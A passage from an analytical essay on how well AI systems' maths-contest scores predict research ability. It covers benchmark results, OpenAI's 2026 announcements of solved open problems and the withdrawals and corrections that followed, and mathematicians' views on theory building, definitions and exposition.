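| Early 2025 | o3-mini: level of Hungary's best eighth-grader | o3-mini: 32% on FrontierMath (OpenAI) or 11% (Epoch AI) | Same model, but more reasoning time in OpenAI's test |
| April–July 2025 | o4-mini: 99.5% on AIME 2025, with Python | o4-mini: 6.3% on Tier 4 | Same model |
| July–September 2025 | OpenAI experimental model: 35/42 at the IMO | GPT-5: 22% on IMProofBench | Different models |
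| April 2026 | Near-perfect on AIME | 2–6% on Riemann-Bench, one-hour limit | Same models or close variants |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% on AIME 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7: 32.8% on Riemann-Bench, no limit | Same model |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5: 98% on the US olympiad | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro: 5/10 on First Proof | Different versions |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5: reported 42/42 on the IMO problems | Claude Opus 5: 68% on Riemann-Bench, no limit | Same model |
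| July–September 2026 | Xiaohongshu, dots-note-3.0: 42/42 at the IMO | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on corrected Tier 4 | Different companies' systems |

Models that scored 90% or more on contests, or nearly identical models, scored anywhere from 2% to 68% on research-level problems, so a high contest score was of very little use for predicting the research-level score. Apart from the first row and the 2025 IMO, the contest scores were close to their maximum. With so little room for them to rise, any improvement on research-level problems was bound to narrow the gap, whether or not contest ability contributed to it.

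### Knowledge, effort, grading and faulty problems

The most natural explanation for the low early scores is that the models lacked the necessary knowledge. *RealMath* turned theorems from papers into questions and supplied the text that came before each theorem, including definitions and notation. OpenAI's o3 answered 49.1% of the questions from mathematics papers in 2025, far more than any model had scored on Tier 4 that summer. But Zhang and colleagues hadn't selected their theorems to be hard, so the result doesn't show how much the extra text helped. On the questions that older models couldn't answer, o3's score dropped to 27.9%. These results do suggest that tests made from exceptionally hard problems understate how often a model can help with the ordinary statements in a paper.

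A model may also fail to see that mathematics it has read applies to a problem. One First Proof problem amounts to a game with biased coins. A player divides one pound among several coins in any proportions, tosses them all, and keeps the shares of those that land heads. Each coin lands heads with probability *p*, so the average winnings are *p* pounds. The problem is to find every *p* for which the chance of winning at least *p* pounds is at least *p*, however the pound is divided. For example, *p* = 0.4 fails when the pound is split equally among three coins. The player then needs at least two heads, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

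The mathematicians who posed it had noticed a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old statement about how often sums of numbers must be non-negative. Known results on the conjecture let them settle the question for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Referees reported that ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all missed the connection, though the conjecture is well documented. ProofCouncil still passed because it had proved the inequality for other values, such as *p* = 2/*k* for every whole number *k* from 6 upwards. Neither solution covers the whole range up to 1/3 in which the inequality may hold, so the "known answer" was incomplete. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature in subject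 or ideas.

The Riemann-Bench reruns showed that effort also explains part of the gap, but extra effort brought only limited gains on First Proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 for nine, roughly 27 times as much, and passed one more problem. The UCLA system cost $4,799 and passed no more problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil spent $951 on Guth's problem alone and got only a partial solution.

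Grading only the final answer should make models look better than they are, and in early 2025 it probably did. There is less sign of this by 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 55.2% on Riemann-Bench, which grades only the answer, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro scored 50% on First Proof, where referees read every step. However, the problems and model versions differ, and First Proof had only ten problems, which gives its score a standard error of about 16 points, so this comparison could miss a moderate effect.

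Faulty problems usually have the opposite effect, because they lower the scores of models that do the mathematics correctly. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Some of the gap people saw in 2025 between contest and research performance therefore came from an error in the answer key. Riemann-Bench probably has fewer such errors, because two experts had to reach each answer independently. The best model still failed on about a quarter of its attempts at that benchmark in October 2026.

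## Have contest-winning systems solved open problems?

An experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the IMO in July 2025, and OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems. Mathematicians consider some of them important, but many of the solutions have not yet been independently checked. They came from newer models than the one tested on the IMO, so they don't show how a single system performs on both contest and open problems.

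An open problem tests more than a hard exam does. It comes with no guarantee that it can be solved, so the solver has to decide whether to prove or refute the statement and, as the stopping calculation showed, when to give up. There is also no answer key, so specialists have to read the argument. In February 2026, Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that OpenAI thought at least five of its ten First Proof solutions were probably correct, but that reviewers had rejected another that the company had been confident about.

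Somebody also has to search the literature, because a problem listed as open may have a solution that the list's maintainer hasn't seen. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, an online briefing, the model had found ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

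### Unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A grid of 100 by 100 points with spacing 1 has 19,800 such pairs. But 72,144 pairs in the same grid are √65 apart, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those pairs exactly 1 apart.

Larger grids can use numbers that are sums of two squares in even more ways, so the average number of unit distances per point grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*, even *n*^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. Disproving the conjecture requires a fixed *δ* > 0 and arrangements of *n* points, for arbitrarily large *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) unit distances.

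An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Noga Alon of Princeton called the conjecture "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, had once tried and failed to disprove it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

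The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, researchers had adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture. The follow-up papers that OpenAI lists include a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, that any *n* numbers have close to *n*² different sums or close to *n*² different products. This follow-up work is better evidence than an announcement because people have to understand a proof to adapt it.

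### A reported counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

There is much less evidence for July's best-known claim. According to Understanding AI, an Anthropic mathematician tweeted that the company's Claude Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture for higher dimensions by finding a counterexample.

According to the conjecture, a map built from polynomials can always be undone by another such map if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The determinant measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it.

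A counterexample can be much easier to check than a long proof. Anyone can calculate the determinant, and a map that sends two different points to the same place has no inverse. A correct counterexample in higher dimensions would still leave the two-variable case open.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says each result solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one.

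One result extends the puzzle about six acquaintances and strangers. The 1964 IMO had already used a harder version, in which 17 people write to one another and each pair discusses one of three topics. Contestants had to prove that at least three people all discuss the same topic with one another. Each person writes to 16 others, so she discusses one topic with at least six of them. If two of those six also discuss that topic with each other, they form the required three with her. If not, the six discuss only the other two topics among themselves, and three of them must share a topic by the same argument as in the original puzzle.

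The same argument shows that 66 people are enough for four topics. For *k* topics, it gives an upper limit that grows roughly like *k*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The number needed is also always more than 2^*k*. To see why, suppose 2^*k* people each have a different string of *k* zeros and ones, and each pair discusses the topic numbered by the first place where their strings differ. No three people can all share a topic, because their strings would need three different digits in the same place, and there are only two digits. Astra's result shows that the number needed grows faster than any exponential, which settles a question Erdős asked.

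Another result determines, in every dimension, the largest volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, for example, the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has the largest possible area, 4.5. *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) describes a third result as the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit on how tightly spheres can be packed in high dimensions.

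OpenAI published Lean versions of all ten proofs. Lean lets users mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and Quartz reports that the code contained no such marks. The proofs' originality is harder to judge. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

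### How many problems did OpenAI solve in October?

In August, The Decoder still described the Millennium Prize Problems as out of AI's reach. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Later that month, the company said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts.

The published counts measure different things. The September claim of "more than 100" came before OpenAI had identified the problems. The 722 manuscripts released since then form 372 families of results, each of which can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The number of families isn't the number of solved problems, because the release includes both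 solutions and significant progress, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the proofs, but according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they put the number of solved questions in the "hundreds".

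Many specialists were astonished. Xiaolei Wu says in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the group theory section covered almost all the major open problems in his field. Roman Sauer found one of his own techniques in the solutions to two problems he considers very far apart, and calls those solutions "deeply creative". Kevin Buzzard was less impressed by the 30 number theory manuscripts he looked at. He considered only seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

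### Errors and withdrawals

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

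The 17 affected manuscripts were 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the final error rate because specialists had barely begun reading the manuscripts. In late November, Infobae still counted only three withdrawals, but it also reported that OpenAI had corrected other papers whose errors invalidated their conclusions. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 had Lean proofs and about 216 did not.

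Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Poor writing also makes the proofs slower to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

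### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a proof that passes Lean's checks may not match the paper or answer the original problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents constructed a breakdown in which a vortex intensifies. They found the proof in about 88 hours and took another 17 to write and verify it in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, said the problem was "apparently" solved but that the proof still needed checking.

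A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does describe a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If both are right, the problem is solved, but Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument. Separately, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

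Another prize problem shows how a valid proof can answer an easier question than the one posed. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists rigorously. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists but did not publish it. After the physicists released the Lean code in November, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that OpenAI had proved only "weak existence", which the official problem statement explicitly says is not enough by itself.

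A weak-existence proof shows that better and better approximations approach something, but not that the result has the required properties. Similarly, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 has terms that get closer and closer to some number, but this fact doesn't tell us which number it is or whether it is, say, a fraction. According to a later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists had released all the material by late November, but their assessments of the parts on other theories were still highly incomplete.

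### Why successes alone don't give a rate

OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the ten August solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 per solution. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many problems it had tried without success. (He reads the $2,000 as the cost per problem, but OpenAI's wording gives it as the total.) If every attempt cost $200, solving ten problems out of 12 would mean a success rate of 83% and a cost of $240 per solution, while solving ten out of 1,000 would mean a success rate of 1% and a cost of $20,000 per solution. OpenAI could have made the same announcement in either case. An olympiad avoids this uncertainty because every entrant gets the same six problems, and a failure on any of them lowers the score.

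For October, OpenAI did say that it had posed about 4,000 problems, so 372 families would suggest a success rate of about 9%. But some families contain only partial progress, some proofs may be wrong, and OpenAI may have left out solutions it considered minor. It also hasn't explained how it chose the problems. Some of the questions were so specific that mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well, which would at least let people compare them with the successes.

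Tests with problems fixed in advance give more useful success rates. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős has 68 problems, of which AI systems reportedly solved two (3%) within a fixed budget and five (7%) across all attempts. Its FrontierMath: Open Problems groups unsolved questions by importance. When The Decoder reported the second solution in August, no system had solved anything in the two most important categories, "Major Advance" and "Breakthrough".

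### Problems that were open until 2026

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) measure AI agents' success rates on problems that other people or systems have recently solved. Their benchmark has 200 problems, of which 110 were open at the start of 2026 but have since been solved, and 90 are still open. They tested seven agents on 50 of these, including 40 solved ones. Each agent had three hours per problem and had to write its proof in Lean.

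The agents worked under three conditions: with no internet access (closed-book), with search limited to material published before 6 January 2026, a date that precedes every known solution, and with the live web. Some agents stopped within minutes, so in separate runs Yao and colleagues responded each time an agent stopped by telling it how much time was left and asking it to continue. The figures below are for the 40 solved problems.

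| Agent | Closed-book, stopping when it chose | Closed-book, told to continue | Live web, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The live-web scores mostly measure how well the agents search. Of the 181 live-web successes, 167 came after the agent had fetched a page containing or linking to a solution. One Erdős problem already had a public Lean proof from a Google DeepMind system. None of the 28 attempts without live web access solved it, but 11 of the 14 with access did. Allowing agents to search the older material made no consistent difference.

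The GPT agents and Claude typically gave up after 20 seconds to four minutes of the 180 minutes available. Giving up early can be sensible when a solution is probably out of reach, but GPT-6.1-sol solved five more problems when it had to continue. Chance may explain part of the increase, since each agent had one attempt per problem in each condition. But most of Claude's continued attempts stalled, with the model repeating that it could make no progress.

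These rates probably overstate how often the agents would solve a typical open problem, because all 40 problems had turned out to be solvable. Three easy problems, which people had solved with short constructions, accounted for 44 of the 53 successes without live access. Of the 21 problems rated most important, the agents solved only one, and only once. On the other hand, the agents had to write in Lean, which may have kept them from giving some solutions they could have explained in ordinary language.

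Contamination is hard to rule out even with new problems. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and OpenAI's models contributed to 46 of those. A newer OpenAI model may have learned from the one that found the solution. Yao and colleagues therefore also report scores that exclude solutions that came from a model's own developer or appeared before the model's training cutoff. With those excluded, GPT-6.1-sol solved four out of 15.

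### The ten months after IMO gold

The unit-distance result came ten months after the 2025 IMO. In the months between, AI systems helped solve several smaller Erdős problems, as Storyboard18 reported in January 2026, and companies tried the first batch of First Proof. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, Timothy Gowers told Sky News that AI systems had progressed that year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician, and then to that of a top researcher.

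For OpenAI, the 2025 gold medals turned out to be an early sign of research ability. This was plausible because the models had written long proofs in ordinary language without an automatic way to check them, which research also requires. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that the company had used general-purpose methods in the hope that they would work beyond mathematics. Tsimerman thinks people who doubt AI were wrong to say that models that could do contest mathematics would never do research mathematics, and that some are now making the same mistake by saying that models won't develop new theories.

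But the timing doesn't show that contest practice helped with research. Suppose general ability rises by one point a month, IMO gold requires 50 points, and solving a major open problem requires 60. The two achievements would then come ten months apart even if contest practice added nothing to research ability. Better models and more computation could have produced both.

Computation during the search explains some of the results better than others. OpenAI used a large group of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and reportedly spent millions of dollars. By contrast, it says that nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports Sutherland's comment to Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt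 claim as unverified until others can use the model. The three-hour figure also excludes the computation used to train the model.

AI systems can produce some kinds of new mathematics without having won contest gold. Yao and colleagues note that systems built around language models had already found new constructions and improved bounds on research questions. FunSearch, published in *Nature* in early 2024, did so before any AI system had won even a silver medal at the IMO. It searched for programs whose output a computer could score, which is very different from writing a proof.

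A gold-medal score does not guarantee success on open problems. GLM 5.2 averaged 32 points on the 2026 IMO problems with the AutoFyn harness, three above the gold cutoff, but its successor, GLM-5.3, solved at most two of the 40 problems in OpenFrontiers without live web access. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differed and only OpenFrontiers required Lean proofs. Google and OpenAI had identical IMO scores in 2025, but Google's systems contributed to four of the 55 AI solutions in OpenFrontiers and OpenAI's contributed to 46. OpenAI's habit of publishing many solutions at once may explain much of that difference.

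If general progress explains both achievements, contest scores can still be a useful early sign, even though one achievement didn't cause the other. They would become less useful if developers started training heavily on olympiad problems to win medals, because scores could then rise without the general progress that made the 2025 results informative.

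## Which parts of mathematical research are not problem solving?

Nearly all the open problems that AI systems have solved were already fully formulated when the systems received them. Like a contest paper, a list of open problems specifies what to prove or refute. Solving problems from the list is therefore weak evidence that the solver could have compiled it.

The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* reports Tao's view that mathematicians have always had to frame problems, devise strategies, carry them out, verify the results and write them up themselves. Contests test the middle steps. The setters choose the question and its definitions, and contestants don't have to consider whether their theorem matters or whether other people could use their proof.

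### Questions, definitions and conjectures

MRI scans used to require patients to lie still for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers showed that a method called compressed sensing could let a scanner build an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, an essay by a mathematician, argues that developing the method involved asking the right questions. It also argues that current AI models would not have known how to ask them, though this is one expert's judgement rather than a test result.

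Some definitions are much more useful than others, even though definitions can't be true or false. For example, mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime number. If they did, 6 could be written as a product of primes in many ways, such as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3. The theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from order, would then need an exception for 1, and so would many theorems that rely on it.

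Conjectures usually start from examples, which can mislead. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give at most 31, not the 32 that the pattern suggests. Asking why new regions appear works better than extending the pattern. Each line adds one region, each crossing adds another, and every set of four points produces one crossing. Six points have 15 pairs and 15 sets of four, which gives 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 regions. In this case, the reasoning that suggests the right conjecture is also most of its proof.

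### Riemann's lecture

In 1853 Bernhard Riemann had to give a lecture to qualify for a teaching post at Göttingen. Avigad (2026) recounts in *The Future of Mathematics* that Riemann offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics, and that Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann was least prepared for. The lecture introduced the general notion of a manifold, a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point but may curve or close up on itself as a whole.

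For example, every point on the Earth's equator is about 10,000 km from the North Pole, measured along the ground. On a plane, a circle with that radius would be about 62,800 km around, but the equator is only about 40,000 km long. Surveyors could therefore discover that the Earth is curved without leaving its surface. Riemann applied this way of thinking to any number of dimensions, so that mathematicians could describe a curved space without placing it inside a larger one. Einstein's general theory of relativity depends on that idea.

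Mathematicians remember Riemann's lecture for its concepts, not for settling an open problem. A strict contest grader might have deducted points, since nobody gave a fully rigorous account of manifolds until the twentieth century. Avigad, of Carnegie Mellon University, credits his colleague Matthew Ballard with observing that reinforcement learning could not have evaluated Riemann's decisions. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever led to success. The benefits of Riemann's ideas were too spread out and came too late to serve as a measure of success. His contemporaries had no early measure either, so the example shows that this work is hard for anyone to grade, but it doesn't show that a machine can't do it.

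In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a former research mathematician, describes a smaller case from his own career. He ranks a theorem from an unpublished paper as his second-best result, although its proof takes only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He then used one of those definitions to solve a classical problem, and that solution made his reputation. He calls the version of himself who solved the problem "a social parasite" of the one who wrote the definitions. His story also shows that the two kinds of work are closely connected, because the solution gave other people evidence that the definition was good.

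### What happens after a proof

At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that after a proof is produced, people have to evaluate and explain it, the community has to accept it and want to use it, and eventually somebody puts it in a textbook (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). He thinks AI is fairly good at producing and checking proofs, but that problems begin at the explanation stage. Nautilus reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in about 250,000 pages, which a specialist reading 20 pages a day would take about 34 years to finish.

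In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) distinguishes a proof from a "motivated explanation", which answers the question "how would you think of that?" Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, says an explanation should introduce a definition only once the reader can see the need for it, whereas a proof may open with one. An explanation can also begin with an idea that turns out to be wrong, while a proof must be correct throughout.

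In the 1986 pentagon game, for example, a contestant could earn full marks by writing down the sum of the squared differences between numbers at non-adjacent corners and checking that it decreases with every move, without explaining where it came from. A motivated explanation might start with a simpler guess, the sum of the squares of all five numbers. If *y* is the negative number and *x* and *z* are its neighbours, a move changes this sum by 2*y*(*x* + *y* + *z*). The sum of squares therefore decreases if *x* + *y* + *z* is positive, but increases if it is negative.

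The player knows only that the five numbers have a positive sum *s*, so the change must also involve the other two. Multiplying each number by the next one around the pentagon brings them in. Three times the sum of squares plus twice the sum of these products changes by 2*ys*, which is always negative. This quantity differs from the contestants' by the constant *s*², so the idea is the same, but a reader can now see how to look for a similar quantity in another game.

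Someone also has to decide which results deserve an explanation. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* defines mathematical judgment as the ability to distinguish a correct but boring result from one that could change how people think about a problem or its field. This ability becomes more valuable when a system can produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, because people can't read them all.

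### Solving as a stand-in for understanding

When proofs were hard to find, someone who proved a new theorem had usually learned the subject and worked out why earlier attempts failed, so mathematicians could treat solved problems as a rough measure of understanding. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for his Caltech lecture of 9 October, Tao (2026) calls problem solving "only a proxy for more valuable long-term goals" and argues that the measure stopped working once AI made proofs abundant. AI developers concentrated on solving problems because programs can check proofs, the work needs no physical experiments, and much of the literature is available as data.

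The Indian Express reports that Tao considers further blind optimisation of problem solving "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compares open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not their destination. What people learn from failed attempts can be more valuable than the solution, so solving a problem too quickly may cut off useful work. Willison (2026) quotes a September passage in which Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising questions to themselves.

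ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that Tao also worries about areas that use mathematics, such as power grids and drug development, where people might let AI solve problems without understanding the solutions. A solution could fit the mathematical model perfectly and still fail to do what people wanted.

AI proofs can add to human understanding, since researchers adapted the main technique of the unit-distance result within a week. Tao's argument is consistent with this, because it requires only that people understand a smaller share of new proofs than they used to. OpenAI's October manuscripts make that plausible.

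Bessis takes his view of the purpose of mathematics from Bill Thurston, a Fields medallist who wrote that its product is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston held that we should ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. Bessis complains that the profession instead gives no credit for definitions and looks down on exposition, which the number theorist G. H. Hardy called "work for second-rate minds". Sanderson illustrates these incentives with Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject, and said he felt freer to take on such work because he had a Fields Medal.

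### Tsimerman and the theory builders

Thurston and Tsimerman could both be right, because Thurston's claim is about what mathematics is for and Tsimerman's is about what machines will be able to do. Tsimerman told Understanding AI that AI will "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts this will take two years. Because of this belief, he no longer takes graduate students. He announced on the day he received his Fields Medal that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

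The failed predictions that Tsimerman points to are a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI will never build theories. But contest problems and open problems have solutions that someone can check, while the value of a new theory may not be clear for decades, so developers can't simply train models to build theories the way they train them to solve problems.

Yu Deng, another 2026 Fields medallist, told Understanding AI that mathematicians will supply new theories and frameworks while AI works out some of the technical details. He expects mathematicians to redefine what counts as technical as AI improves. His view may well describe how they will adapt, but it is a poor prediction about AI, because no achievement could disprove it if people reclassify whatever AI learns to do as technical detail.

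Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, places Tsimerman at the problem-solving end of a continuum with theory building at the other end. Contests never appealed to Woit. He asks why anyone would work on intricate problems chosen for their elementary solutions when they could be learning powerful non-elementary mathematics. In the summer of 2026 he said he hadn't seen AI agents do anything new and important that he would care about, but that this might be a matter of time. Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014, had gone further in March, saying he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept", according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Both comments came before the October manuscripts, which impressed many specialists.

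### One ability or several?

Tsimerman's career suggests that people can develop these abilities through problem solving. After a perfect score at the 2004 IMO, he went to Princeton, where his adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him hard problems that he mostly failed to solve. Sarnak wanted him to learn where the difficulties lay and form intuitions about the answers. Later, Tsimerman set out to show that he could choose his own problems. He looked for fields where tools he already knew would give him an advantage over the specialists, and he and two colleagues proved Griffiths' conjecture by building a framework that others could use. Sarnak calls him both a problem solver and a theory builder.

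Even so, Tsimerman needed years of research after the IMO, and he is one exceptional person. People who spend months on a problem also inevitably learn things besides its solution. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* summarises Tao's view that AI-assisted proofs lose valuable side effects of human proofs, including expertise, new research directions and a record of instructive dead ends. Some of this loss is avoidable, because developers could publish the text of an AI system's failed attempts. But a model may learn to solve problems without learning to recognise which of its failures suggest a better question.

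Bradford complains that models write poor olympiad problems, and *Soohak* reports a weak link between solving problems and diagnosing flawed ones. Both suggest that a model can be good at solving problems without being good at posing them. However, Bradford's evidence is personal experience, and noticing that a question makes no sense is only a small part of framing a good one.

### Grading a conjecture

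Mathematicians' conjectures should at least be plausible, but some are false. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) took a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and gave GPT models three passes at solving them. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these 125 answers held up when language models reviewed them. If that rate applies to the counterexamples alone, about 59 of the 200 conjectures were false as written. This estimate is uncertain because no experts checked the answers. Some counterexamples may also exploit careless wording without refuting what the mathematician meant, so the study examined how well they matched the intended conjectures.

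This experiment measured how well models resolve conjectures rather than how well they make them. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) comes closer to measuring how well they make them. It uses an AI agent called HypothesiX to search for new conjectures and proposes a benchmark for whether they are non-trivial. It cites the mathematician Bryan Birch's proposal for a mathematical Turing test, which would assess whether a machine-assisted discovery is significant. Non-triviality is easier to measure than significance, but it can be a bad substitute. Bessis's theorem was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, while a claim about the trillionth digit of an arbitrary number might be very hard to settle and useless.

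A more direct approach is to compare a model's choices with those of mathematicians. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) measures interest by which results mathematicians single out in papers and formal libraries. It finds that mathematicians largely agree on what is interesting, and that preferences differ between individual authors but not between subfields. It would therefore be reasonable to use graders from several fields. The paper also warns that a language model may appear to have good taste because it has memorised which results became well known. An examiner could avoid this by using theorems published after the model's training, but would then have to wait to learn which ones mathematicians took up.

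It can take a long time to see whether a new idea is good, and early signs can mislead. Patel notes in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with its circular orbits, was at first less accurate than the older model with the Earth at the centre. A judge who looked only at predictions would have rejected it. Judging by beauty wouldn't have worked either. Kepler found it beautiful that the gaps between the planets' orbits should match the five regular solids, and he was convinced that they did, but he was wrong.

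### Grading definitions and explanations

A definition could be scored by how much it shortens proofs. If it takes 100 lines to set up and shortens each of 30 existing proofs by 20 lines, it saves a net 500 lines. A program could calculate this score for definitions in a formal library. But the score would have undervalued manifolds when Riemann introduced them, because most of the proofs that use them did not yet exist.

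Sanderson says of exposition that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations", but he suggests that readers can check whether it is clear where each new idea in an explanation came from. Experts have a poor impression of AI's exposition. At Harvard in November, Tao said that AI "still cannot write a good textbook", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

Researchers could measure how well an explanation works, instead of relying on impressions, by randomly dividing 100 graduate students into two groups, giving each group a different explanation of the same proof, and asking everyone to prove a related theorem. If 30 of 50 students succeeded with one explanation and 20 of 50 with the other, the difference would be 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, which is barely enough to rule out chance. Comparing two explanations would therefore take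 the time of 100 trained people.

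## How does a contest program differ from a change to a large codebase?

Software seems easier to grade than a definition or an explanation because a computer can run it, and contests and repository benchmarks both use this. But contest setters write a problem, its solution and its tests to fit together, whereas people who build repository benchmarks usually take all three from work that programmers did for other reasons.

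### A contest task: periods that break even

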